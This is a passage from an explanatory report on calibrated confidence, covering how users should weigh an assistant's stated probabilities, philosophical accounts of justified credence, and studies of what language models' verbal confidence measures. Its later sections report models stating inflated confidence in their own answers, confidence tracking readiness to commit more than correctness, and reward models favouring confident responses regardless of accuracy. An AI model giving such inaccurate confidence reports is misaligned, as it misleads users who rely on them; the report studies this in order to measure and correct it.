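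How serious that is for the user is disputed. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets and one can choose a method that promises calibration on the sets one cares about. That is reasonable advice for a railway historian who will ask hundreds of similar questions, but it is less helpful to someone who is asking about one town and doesn't know whether to count the question as history, transport or local trivia.

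*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the claim that calibration within groups makes equal risk scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. To know this, proponents must already have solved the reference class problem for the people concerned, since otherwise they can't tell whether these groups are the ones that determine an individual's probability. But if they had a general method for finding the right class, they would know what each score meant without appealing to calibration. The argument seems right about what a score means for an individual. A user can still reasonably prefer an assistant that is calibrated on history questions to one that is calibrated only overall, because this removes one known source of error.

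### Evidence the assistant never had

Suppose the user has settled on a class, and the assistant is calibrated within it and marks a claim "80%". She also asks a neighbour, who shakes his head. If she has asked them both the same questions before, she can check their joint record. Suppose that of 100 claims the assistant marked "80%", the neighbour shook his head at 20, of which 8 were true, and 72 of the other 80 were true. The assistant's 80% matches the overall record, since 80 of the 100 claims were true. But the user's credence should be 0.4, because only 8 of the 20 claims the neighbour rejected were true. The assistant's 80% is an average over both groups of claims, which the neighbour can tell apart but the assistant can't.

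Without a joint record, she would have to guess how the two are related, and they could be related in many ways. DeGroot gives an example of two calibrated experts who only ever say 25% or 75%, and whose predictions together leave no doubt about the outcome. The first county in this table adapts the example to railways, and the second reverses the pattern.

| What the two sources say | First county | Second county |
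|---|---|---|
| Both say 75% | 9 towns, all with a railway | 1 town, without a railway |
| Both say 25% | 1 town, with a railway | 9 towns, all without a railway |
| One says 75%, the other 25% | 6 towns, all without a railway | 6 towns, all with a railway |

Each source is calibrated in both counties. In the first county, for example, a source gives a 75% chance of a railway for 12 towns, and 9 of them had one. But if both sources give 25% for a town in that county, the town certainly had a railway. A user who knew only that each source was calibrated would have concluded that it probably had none.

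Now suppose the user has to answer yes or no. If she always follows the same source and says yes when it reports 75%, she gets 12 of the 16 towns right in each county. If she says yes when *either* source reports 75%, she gets 15 right in the second county but only 9 in the first. If she says yes only when *both* do, she gets 15 right in the first and 9 in the second. Each way of combining the sources does better than following one source in one county and worse in the other.

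In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that this problem is general. They assume two or more agents, human or machine, who each give a calibrated probability for the same yes-or-no questions. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns those probabilities alone into a yes or a no. They call a strategy *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the questions and however the agents' predictions are related. They prove that every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same agent.

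The proof starts from a strategy that doesn't always follow the same agent. For each agent, there must then be some combination of probabilities on which the strategy's answer differs from that agent's. Peng and colleagues use this combination to build a set of questions on which the strategy does worse than that agent and no better than any of the others. Joining these sets gives a case in which the strategy does worse than every agent.

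The one exception is that a strategy can safely switch to another agent who says exactly 0% or 100%, because a calibrated agent who is certain is always right. A report of 95% isn't enough, because it may be far from calibrated in the cases where the agents disagree. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that either the human or the algorithm should normally decide, and the other should override only obvious mistakes.

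The theorem shows only that calibration by itself can't rule out failure when a person's judgement is combined with an AI's, not that such combinations usually fail. It concerns the number of correct yes-or-no answers, not how good the resulting credences are. It also assumes that the human is calibrated, which few users could show about themselves. Peng and colleagues point out that successful ways of combining predictions rely on something the theorem leaves out, either independent errors or data about how the predictions and outcomes are related. Using upco and then giving a yes-or-no answer can do worse than every agent, but in the cases where Easwaran and colleagues recommend upco, the listener has further grounds for it, such as independence.

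A second result shows what calibration can achieve when it takes the other party's opinion into account. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about each patient. They discuss a new case each day for many days. The model outputs a number, the doctor responds with her own, the model revises, and they continue until the two numbers are close enough. They then learn the true outcome.

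Collina and colleagues require both parties to be *conversation-calibrated*. For example, on the days when the model said 60% in the third round, just after the doctor said 40%, the event must have happened 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the doctor as well as the model. Ordinary calibration would allow the model's 60% to be right on average but wrong whenever the doctor had just said 40%.

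If both parties meet this condition over enough days, then on all but a fraction δ of the days they come within ε of each other in at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \delta}$$

rounds. On those days their final predictions also have a lower squared error than the first predictions of either party, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. The bound is a generous one. To guarantee agreement within five percentage points on nine days out of ten, it allows up to 4,000 rounds. In a variant, the parties exchange only the action each thinks best, such as a treatment, and the bound falls to 1/(εδ), where ε now measures how much worse either party thinks the other's recommended action is.

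The two theorems are compatible because their assumptions differ. Peng and colleagues assume that each agent is calibrated on its own, as both experts are in DeGroot's example. But neither expert would be conversation-calibrated if he heard the other's figure and stuck to his own, since the event's frequency given both figures is either 0 or 1. Collina and colleagues also let both parties learn from the outcomes of earlier days. They give an efficient method for making any model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. No such method exists for the doctor, so we still have to assume that she meets the condition.

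Fully rational Bayesians who share a correct prior meet the condition automatically, and for them the result holds for a single conversation with probability 1 − δ. A user asking about one railway isn't in that position, so if the assistant lowers its figure after hearing about her neighbour, she needs a record of its revised answers as well as its first ones to know how far to rely on the new figure.

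### Calibrated and useless

A listener can also adopt a correct number and learn nothing from it. Suppose 60% of the towns people ask about had a railway, and a source says "60%" every time. The source is perfectly calibrated, but for a user who already knew the base rate, it only repeats the user's own prior probability. DeGroot calls such a source the useless forecaster. The perfect forecaster, at the other extreme, says only 0% or 100% and is always right.

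A good calibration score is poor evidence of expertise, because a source can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by using a partly random method that relies only on past forecasts and outcomes.

DeGroot compares calibrated sources by *refinement*, a standard he developed with Stephen Fienberg. Source A is at least as refined as source B if we could imitate B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's. The imitation has to reproduce the statistical pattern of B's forecasts, but needn't match them on each occasion. A listener who can hear only one of them should then prefer A, whatever decision she faces. Every calibrated source is at least as refined as the useless forecaster, since she can imitate that forecaster by ignoring the source and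 saying "60%".

Refinement doesn't rank every pair of sources. One source might be certain about some of the towns that had railways and unsure about the rest, while another is certain only about some of the towns that didn't. Which is better depends on whether the user would lose more by wrongly concluding that a town had a railway or by wrongly concluding that it didn't. Even when one source is more refined than another, consulting both can help, because the less refined source may have information that the other lacks.

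In Dunn's medical example, 70 of 100 patients with swollen fingers have a broken finger. One process uses only the swelling and gives every patient a 70% chance of a break. Another also uses pain. It gives a 50% chance to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have a break, and a 90% chance to the 50 with a lot of pain, 45 of whom do. Both processes are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would choose the second.

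The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, captures both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a source gives the probability $b_j$ to $n_j$ of its $N$ claims, and a share $r_j$ of those are true. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}(r_j - b_j)^2 + \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\, r_j(1 - r_j)$$

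The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for both of Dunn's processes. The second sum is small when the source sorts claims into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false, which this report calls discrimination. The second sum is 0.21 for the process that uses only swelling and 0.17 for the one that also uses pain.

A listener who has the record can correct miscalibration but not poor discrimination. Suppose another assistant is asked whether each of 1,000 towns had a railway, and 600 of them did. It reports 99% confidence in a railway for 600 towns, of which 540 had one, and 1% for the other 400, of which 60 had one. The assistant is badly overconfident, but a user who knows its record can read "99%" as 90% and "1%" as 15%. She then has a calibrated source that separates the towns well. She can't get this from the source that always says "60%", because it gives her no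 way to tell one town from another.

Even without the correction, the overconfident assistant's Brier score is about 0.12, against 0.24 for the source that always says "60%". The correction lowers the assistant's score to about 0.105. Dunn makes the same comparison with burglar alarms. One alarm responds to a sound by reporting a burglar with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The other responds to a shadow with 96% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Most people would rather own the second alarm even though it is slightly overconfident, at least if both respond to about the same share of burglars.

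Uncorrected overconfidence can still cost a user money. If she believes the assistant's "99%" when such claims are true only 90% of the time, she will pay 95p for a ticket that pays £1 if the railway ran, and lose 5p on average. With the useless source she would have declined the ticket. The assistant has a better Brier score overall, but she can still lose money by relying on it when her decision depends on the difference between 90% and 99%.

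Recalibration works only if the source errs consistently. If the assistant is overconfident one month and cautious the next, its past "99%" answers are a poor guide to the new ones. The correction also depends on the base rate. This assistant said "99%" for 90% of the towns with a railway and 15% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose the user now asks about a region where only a fifth of towns had a railway, and those two rates stay the same. A "99%" then raises her odds from 1:4 to 6:4, a credence of 0.6, so the recalibrated figure of 0.90 would be much too high.

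### Does the listener need to know the record?

Most people who use an assistant have never seen its calibration record. Suppose the assistant is calibrated, and they adopt its 80% confidence in a claim without checking. Reductionists about testimony would say their credence is unjustified, because reductionists require the listener to have reasons for thinking the source reliable.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process or rests on a reliable sign of the truth. Beddor (2026) writes in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* that nobody can discover this dimension of justification by reflection alone. For full beliefs, reliability is usually the proportion that are true. A credence of 0.8 isn't straightforwardly true or false, so reliabilists need another measure for credences.

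Dunn measures reliability by calibration across actual and nearby cases. He argues against measuring it by closeness to the truth, as the Brier score does, with an example about birds. One process sees a patch of blue in a tree and is 95% confident that there is a blue jay, and there is one 95% of the time. A second sees red and is 70% confident that there is a cardinal, and there is one only 70% of the time because berries are red too. A third sees blue and is only 60% confident that there is a blue jay, although there is one 95% of the time. Lower Brier scores are better, so the third process, at 0.17, ranks as more reliable than the second, at 0.21. Dunn thinks this is plainly the wrong result, because the second process responds to its evidence as well as it could and the third doesn't.

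Dunn applies the point to testimony. Suppose a juror will accept what a witness says only if the witness is justified in believing it, and the witness reports being 60% confident that the attacker had brown hair. If reliability were closeness to the truth, such middling confidence would tend to count as poorly justified. Dunn thinks it could be highly justified. But he doesn't claim that justification requires only reliability, and he allows that a good process needs other virtues, such as discrimination.

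According to *What is justified credence?* (2018), the basic idea of Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* is that a credence of *x* in a claim is justified if the claim's objective probability, given that the person has the ground she bases the credence on, is about *x*. *What is justified credence?* argues that this account is equivalent to one based on Dunn's measure once we identify a process by the ground it starts from. The probability of the claim given the ground is then the share of nearby cases with that ground in which the claim is true.

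On these accounts, the calibration record only has to exist, and nobody needs to have written it down. If the user's ground for a credence of 0.8 is that this assistant said "80%", her credence is justified as long as claims like hers are true in 80% of the nearby cases where the assistant says "80%".

But the reference class problem also applies to a user's ground for her credence. Suppose she would have adopted "80%" from any website. Then her ground seems to be only that she read it on a screen, and claims given 80% across all such screens might be true only 60% of the time. Her credence is unjustified, even though the assistant she happened to ask is perfectly calibrated. A user who would have been suspicious of an unfamiliar website has a better ground, even if she has never counted how often the assistant is right.

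Tang considers someone who draws a ball from an urn in which half the balls are white. She sees that the ball is white and numbered 73, but bases her credence on the number alone and is 0.5 confident that ball 73 is white. Her credence matches the frequency given her ground, but she ignores the colour she can see. *What is justified credence?* replies that her credence is properly based but is not the one her total evidence supports. The same goes for a user who ignores private evidence by staying at 0.8 after her neighbour has shaken his head.

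One objection is that reliability isn't enough when the listener has her own reasons for doubt. Suppose the user has read, wrongly, that the assistant exaggerates its confidence, and adopts its 80% credence anyway. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, draws on William Alston's work to argue that a person's own perspective can defeat the justification of a reliably based credence. On this view, the user doesn't have to know the assistant's record, but she can't ignore apparent evidence that it is bad.

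Another objection concerns unlucky users. Two users could have the same experiences with assistants that seem equally good, even though one assistant's "80%" answers are right only half the time on questions neither user has tried. Reliabilism seems to imply that only one of them is justified in adopting 0.8, although neither has done anything wrong. Beddor discusses the traditional version, in which a demon deceives one of two otherwise identical people. Reliabilists can say that the deceived person is blameless but still unjustified, or they can judge reliability by how her way of forming opinions works under normal conditions.

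*What is justified credence?* raises a different difficulty. It is unclear why anyone should value calibration, because it is too easy to achieve. If a person has a credence in the negation of every claim she considers, as well as in the claim itself, she can be perfectly calibrated by giving them all 0.5. The paper proposes instead that a credence is justified if no other credence has a higher expected accuracy given the person's ground, with the expectation based on objective probabilities. On standard measures of accuracy, this credence is again the one that matches the objective probability. The user should still have a credence of 0.8, but the reason is that it is the best available estimate of the truth.

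Beddor objects that all these accounts allow fully justified credences that break the laws of probability. A user could get a credence of 0.8 that a railway ran from one calibrated source, and a credence of 0.3 that none did from another. Each credence could match its own ground, but they add up to 1.1 when they should add up to 1. His own account therefore evaluates the credences a person has before any evidence by their average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. To avoid Dunn's objection about middling credences, he suggests that the standard for "reliable enough" is the highest score the person could achieve on that topic.

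The user with 13 true claims out of 20 could reasonably have ended at 0.64 or 0.70, depending on her starting point, and she couldn't tell from the record which starting point was right. Beddor's approach implies that this depends on how assistants like this one actually perform. If their "80%" answers are nearly always right about 80% of the time, the expectation worth ten answers was more reliable, even if she had no way of knowing it.

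That may be the right account of when her credence is justified, but she can't use it to decide what to do. If an assistant's "80%" claims are true 65% of the time and she has no access to the record, nothing prompts her to correct the number. To recalibrate, she has to know the record herself or rely on someone who does.

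## What a language model's stated confidence measures

A user can correct an assistant's "80%" only if the assistant's errors are consistent, and that depends on what produces the number. An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers can get at least four numbers from such a model, and they call all of them confidence.

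### Four numbers for one answer

Before a model answers "Yes" or "No" to the question about the railway, it gives each word a probability, called a token probability, which might be 0.97 for "Yes". If a researcher asks the question ten times and the model answers "Yes" nine times, its agreement across samples is 0.9. A researcher who can see the model's activations (its internal numbers as it processes text) can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the answer is right. The probe might give 0.7. Anyone can also ask the model how confident it is, and it might write "80%".

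An ordinary user sees only the written 80%. The model generates it the same way as any other text, so it may not match the other three numbers.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports experiments that blocked, swapped and altered activations at different points in the text to trace how three open models produce their stated confidence. The models gathered information from the words of their answer, stored it at the position just after the answer, and retrieved it when they wrote a number. The stored information also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. So these models assess their answers before anyone asks for a number, but they might not be assessing whether the answers are true.

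### Readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of correctness. The design comes from experiments in which rodents choose left or right and then either wait for a reward or give up and start again. In the language model version, the model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees its answer again and rates the chance that it is right, using either one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. The model then sees the question and its answer once more and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which sends "I don't know".

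Kumaran could then use AUROC to compare how well the same rating predicted whether an answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to it. For correctness, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For commitment, it is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to has a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer it withheld.

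The confidence ratings predicted commitment better than correctness, by 0.16 on average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. Four of the eight model configurations reason at length before answering. In the other four, which include GPT-4o, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. Calibrated token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80, and on average they predicted commitment about as well as correctness. Among the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before writing it, so the final token probability leaves out most of the uncertainty.

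If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some threshold, the rating will predict abstention perfectly, however badly it tracks the truth. This alone could make ratings predict abstention better than correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from each rating the part that token probabilities could predict. For the labelled ratings of the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse test, Kumaran removed from the token probabilities the part they shared with the ratings, and the remainder still separated right answers from wrong ones (0.69).

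Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that doesn't reduce to evidence for the answer. But the rating may instead be an imperfect estimate of correctness that also guides whether the model commits to an answer. Errors in that estimate would then predict abstention but not correctness, which is what the test found. Listeners don't need to decide between these explanations, because on either one, part of the stated confidence tracks how the assistant will behave and not whether its answer is correct.

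The activations of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, are consistent with this. Kumaran trained probes at the position just after the answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. A probe for the model's later decision whether to abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe reached 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53.

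Kumaran also changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. Subtracting the average activations for the 100 lowest-rated answers from the average for the 100 highest-rated gives a direction associated with high stated confidence. Kumaran removed the part of this direction that also correlated with token probabilities, then added the remainder, or its reverse, while Gemma 4 was choosing whether to answer. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with.

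The steering result comes from one model, with 200 questions in each condition. Kumaran didn't try to separate the two directions in the older Gemma 3 because they were too similar. A direction specific to token probabilities also shifted abstention. The experiment shows that an internal state connected with the ratings can change the decision, but not that the written number has any effect.

When an assistant also gives high numbers to wrong answers it is ready to stand behind, those numbers have a lower likelihood ratio, so a listener should update less on them. For example, an assistant might give 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and write "80%" whenever it is ready to commit, which it is for 80 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for "80%" is then 4/3, so a user who starts at even odds should move to a probability of about 0.57. Recalibration gives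 the same figure, since 80 of the 140 answers marked "80%" are right, but it doesn't help her tell which of the 140 those are.

### Does confidence change what a model does?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether models use confidence at all. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right.

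GPT-4o's token-based confidence in the first round, when it could not abstain, predicted which questions it would later decline to answer. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. GPT-4o was equally likely to abstain or answer when its first-round confidence was about 77%, and the shift between the two was gradual.

Steering Gemma 3 from the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence extreme cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and about 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The result is a little less striking given that they built the steering direction by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions where that preference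 was weak, so one would expect it to affect abstention.

Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analysed, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The later experiment examines that mismatch.

If an assistant withholds the answers it is least confident of, the fact that it gives an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct. For GPT-4o this evidence would be fairly weak, because accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If the assistant has already used much the same signal to decide which answers to show, its stated confidence in those answers is also less informative.

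### Whose answer it is

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question with an answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, on a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

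| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Written percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Label from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The increase varied widely between models. For written percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama 3.1 model and 35.4 points in the larger Qwen3 model. Calibration was also worse when the answers appeared to be the models' own. For written percentages, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 17.9 points higher.

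The models rated each of the four options in turn. Only one option could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when each option was presented as the model's own answer, and still between 135% and 243% when the options were presented as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in that answer. This can be a reasonable inference, because if an assistant is right 70% of the time, its choice of 1948 is evidence for 1948. But in the exam the researchers presented every option as the model's own, including ones it would never have picked, so this evidence was misleading and may have made the calibration look worse than it would in normal use. The same pattern also appeared without listed options, where written percentages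 rose by 10.1 points on school arithmetic problems and by 16.5 points on an open-ended version of the exam. One prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and this small difference in wording could account for some of the effect.

Recalibration can correct this kind of inflation if the track record comes from ordinary conversations, where the assistant is judging its own answers. A record from tests in which the model judged other people's answers will make the assistant's confidence in its own answers look more accurate than it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose exploiting the bias by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. A user could try this by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be right, but she would need a separate track record for the numbers she got that way.

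The same experiments suggest where the overconfidence comes from. The researchers compared each model with its base version, before instruction tuning trained it to act as an assistant rather than just predict text. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but added 13.1 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. The researchers also cite earlier work finding that the reward models used in such training often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct.

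### Asking again in other words

A language model's stated confidence can depend on the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. They kept each answer fixed and asked for the probability that it was correct, then reworded the request, and then asked for the probability that it was *in*correct. The numbers changed by 4 to 8 points on average. The wording alone pushed 4% to 9% of answers across the 80% mark, so a user who relied only on answers at 80% or above would treat those answers differently depending on how she asked.

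Small models can be far less stable. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the choice format, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 2, and a pass would score 0. Before running the tests, they pre-registered a standard that the rankings from any two of these formats had to correlate at 0.6 or more. The highest correlation was 0.25, and the correlation between the numbers and the choices was −0.07.

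Of the 15,000 numbers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions where they gave such a number. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a source that was 90% confident and understood the rules would always answer.

How much this instability harms recalibration depends on how a change of wording affects the numbers. If it shifts them all by a similar amount, a user can keep one wording and correct for it. If it changes which answers get the high numbers, as it did in the Qwen models, she can learn almost nothing about one format from a record for another.

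New evidence can also move a stated confidence the wrong way, at least in older models. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o arithmetic problems with misleading explanations. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly, from 92% to 88%, but its accuracy was only 17%. Such errors matter when a user gives an assistant new information and asks again.

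### Asking for more answers

A user can repeat the original question, rather than the question about confidence, and see whether the answer changes. Meyer and colleagues collected three further answers to each trivia question. Agreement among them predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Sonnet 5. The confidence each model stated with its first answer was a much better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94.

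Agreement did badly partly because the models repeated their mistakes. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three further answers repeated the error. The same happened with two of Sonnet 5's eight errors. Even if every right answer got unanimous support, DeepSeek Flash would be only 2.25 times as likely to be unanimous on a right answer as on a wrong one, and Sonnet 5 only four times as likely. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but both are far below the ratio of 64 that three independent reports of 80% would give.

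Meyer and colleagues also checked the answer key. Of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors, four were right answers that the scoring had marked wrong, and one came from a disputed question that the researchers dropped. When a model is confident in a right answer that the key marks wrong, the answer counts as a confident mistake, and the model seems more overconfident than it is. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, however, so they would have missed any wrong answer that the key had accepted.

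Ghosh and colleagues reached the opposite ranking with their small models, where agreement among ten samples was more informative than stated confidence. They measured this by *resolution*, which is how widely the frequency of truth varies between groups of answers with different confidence levels. It is the part of the Brier score that rewards discrimination. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, resolution could have been at most 0.202:

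| Signal | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 3.7 points | 0.171 |
| Probe of activations | 0.052 | 5.0 points | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.064 | 7.0 points | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error in the table but the worst Brier score. The researchers had already calibrated it, and in nine of the ten model-task combinations the calibrated figures never rose above 50%. They stayed close to the base rate, like the reports of DeGroot's useless forecaster.

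The two results may differ because the Qwen models are small, or because Meyer and colleagues drew only three further answers, which allows just four levels of agreement. A user can't assume that either ranking holds for the model she is using.

The resolution figures are also weaker evidence than the failed test of the three formats. Ghosh and colleagues had pre-registered a prediction that agreement would have the lowest calibration error and stated confidence the highest, which failed because the three signals came out too close together. The 842 questions come from a follow-up that they designed after seeing results from five depths, in which they re-ran their probes at 21 depths in each network. The probes could predict whether a model's samples would disagree from about 7% of the way through the network for factual recall, and from about 28% for reasoning. But in nine of the eleven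 recall cases, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as the probe, so the early signal may reflect only the kind of question.

### How accurate recent models are

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when researchers simply ask assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters for a percentage, more than 90% of the replies are close to the maximum, whether the answer is right or wrong. Probes of the same models on the same questions distinguish right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8, so the models hold some information about their own errors that their stated percentages don't reflect.

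Much larger models can show the same fault. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) is an audit of question-answering agents built on leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

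A user who knew this record would read GPT-5.6 Sol's "98%" as about 82%, but she would still learn very little from it. In the tests with buried evidence, the model stated 90% or more for 118 answers, 96 of them right, and less than 90% for five, one of them right. It therefore gave high confidence to 96 of its 97 right answers and 22 of its 26 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If she already knew that the model got 79% of such questions right, a stated confidence of 90% or more would raise her estimate only to 81%. A figure below 90% would lower her estimate by much more, but five answers are too few to show how much.

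*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares leading models on a small private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. A source that wrote "50%" every time would score 0.25. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and longer reasoning generally did better, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, so a user can't assume that an update has made a model's stated confidence more accurate.

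Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, but it reported clearly higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so recalibration should correct its reports well.

Models can also state how likely they are to succeed at something they haven't yet tried. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a problem it solved had a higher probability than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time. That is well below the results on trivia, but the model had left out the problems it gave less than a 50% chance, and those might have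 been the easiest to tell apart from the ones it could solve.

### Training for accurate numbers

Developers often train models on questions with checkable answers by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model writes next to its answer, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. The reward also distorts token probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) explains that the expected reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on a single option, even if that option is right only 80% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

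One remedy is to make inaccurate confidence costly. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the reward for a right answer with the Brier score of the model's stated confidence, and it asks for confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. In a simple version of such a reward, let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated probability:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

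$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer that is 80% likely to be right, writing "100%" costs 0.20 on average and writing "80%" costs 0.16. A rule that makes the honest number the best one in this way is called a *proper scoring rule*.

The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer, write "0%", and incur no penalty. With both terms, a model that accurately states its probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*², so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

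*SanSi* applies the idea to a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing its confidence as text. The model samples an option, and its reward is 1 or 0, minus the probability it gave that option. A confident wrong answer therefore costs more than a hesitant one. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the model's probability for option *k* and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the probability it ought to have, the average update follows

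$$\sum_k (d_k - p_k)\,\nabla p_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_k (p_k - d_k)^2$$

so on average training lowers the squared error, as it would if the developers had used the Brier score directly. (The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the model's parameters change.) In three training runs the calibration error was 9.3, 7.1 and 6.4 points, against 9.9, 10.0 and 7.9 with ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was about the same. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the developers know the correct label they can apply the scoring rule directly and avoid the noise that sampling adds. These gains are modest, and they concern probabilities over a fixed list of options, which may not carry over to a percentage in a chat.

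*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that reflects how much its own sampled answers agree. The pre-registered version failed, and the method worked only with changes made afterwards. Even when such training succeeds, a model that learns to report agreement will be confident in any mistake it makes consistently.

A Brier reward uses the correct answers instead, so it can also teach a model to lower its confidence on mistakes that it repeats, but only to the extent that something in the model distinguishes those questions from the ones it gets right. If a model learned a false closing date from a website and has no sign that the site is unreliable, the best confidence it can report is the share of such answers that are true, which a user could calculate from the model's track record.

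## How people respond to stated confidence

Even an accurate confidence report is useful only if the reader responds to it sensibly. Psychologists studied how people respond to the confidence of human witnesses and advisers long before anyone could ask a language model for a percentage. In all these experiments, it matters whether participants found out which claims were true, because those who didn't had no track record with which to recalibrate a source's figures and had to rely on what they already knew or assumed.

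### When a confident witness is wrong

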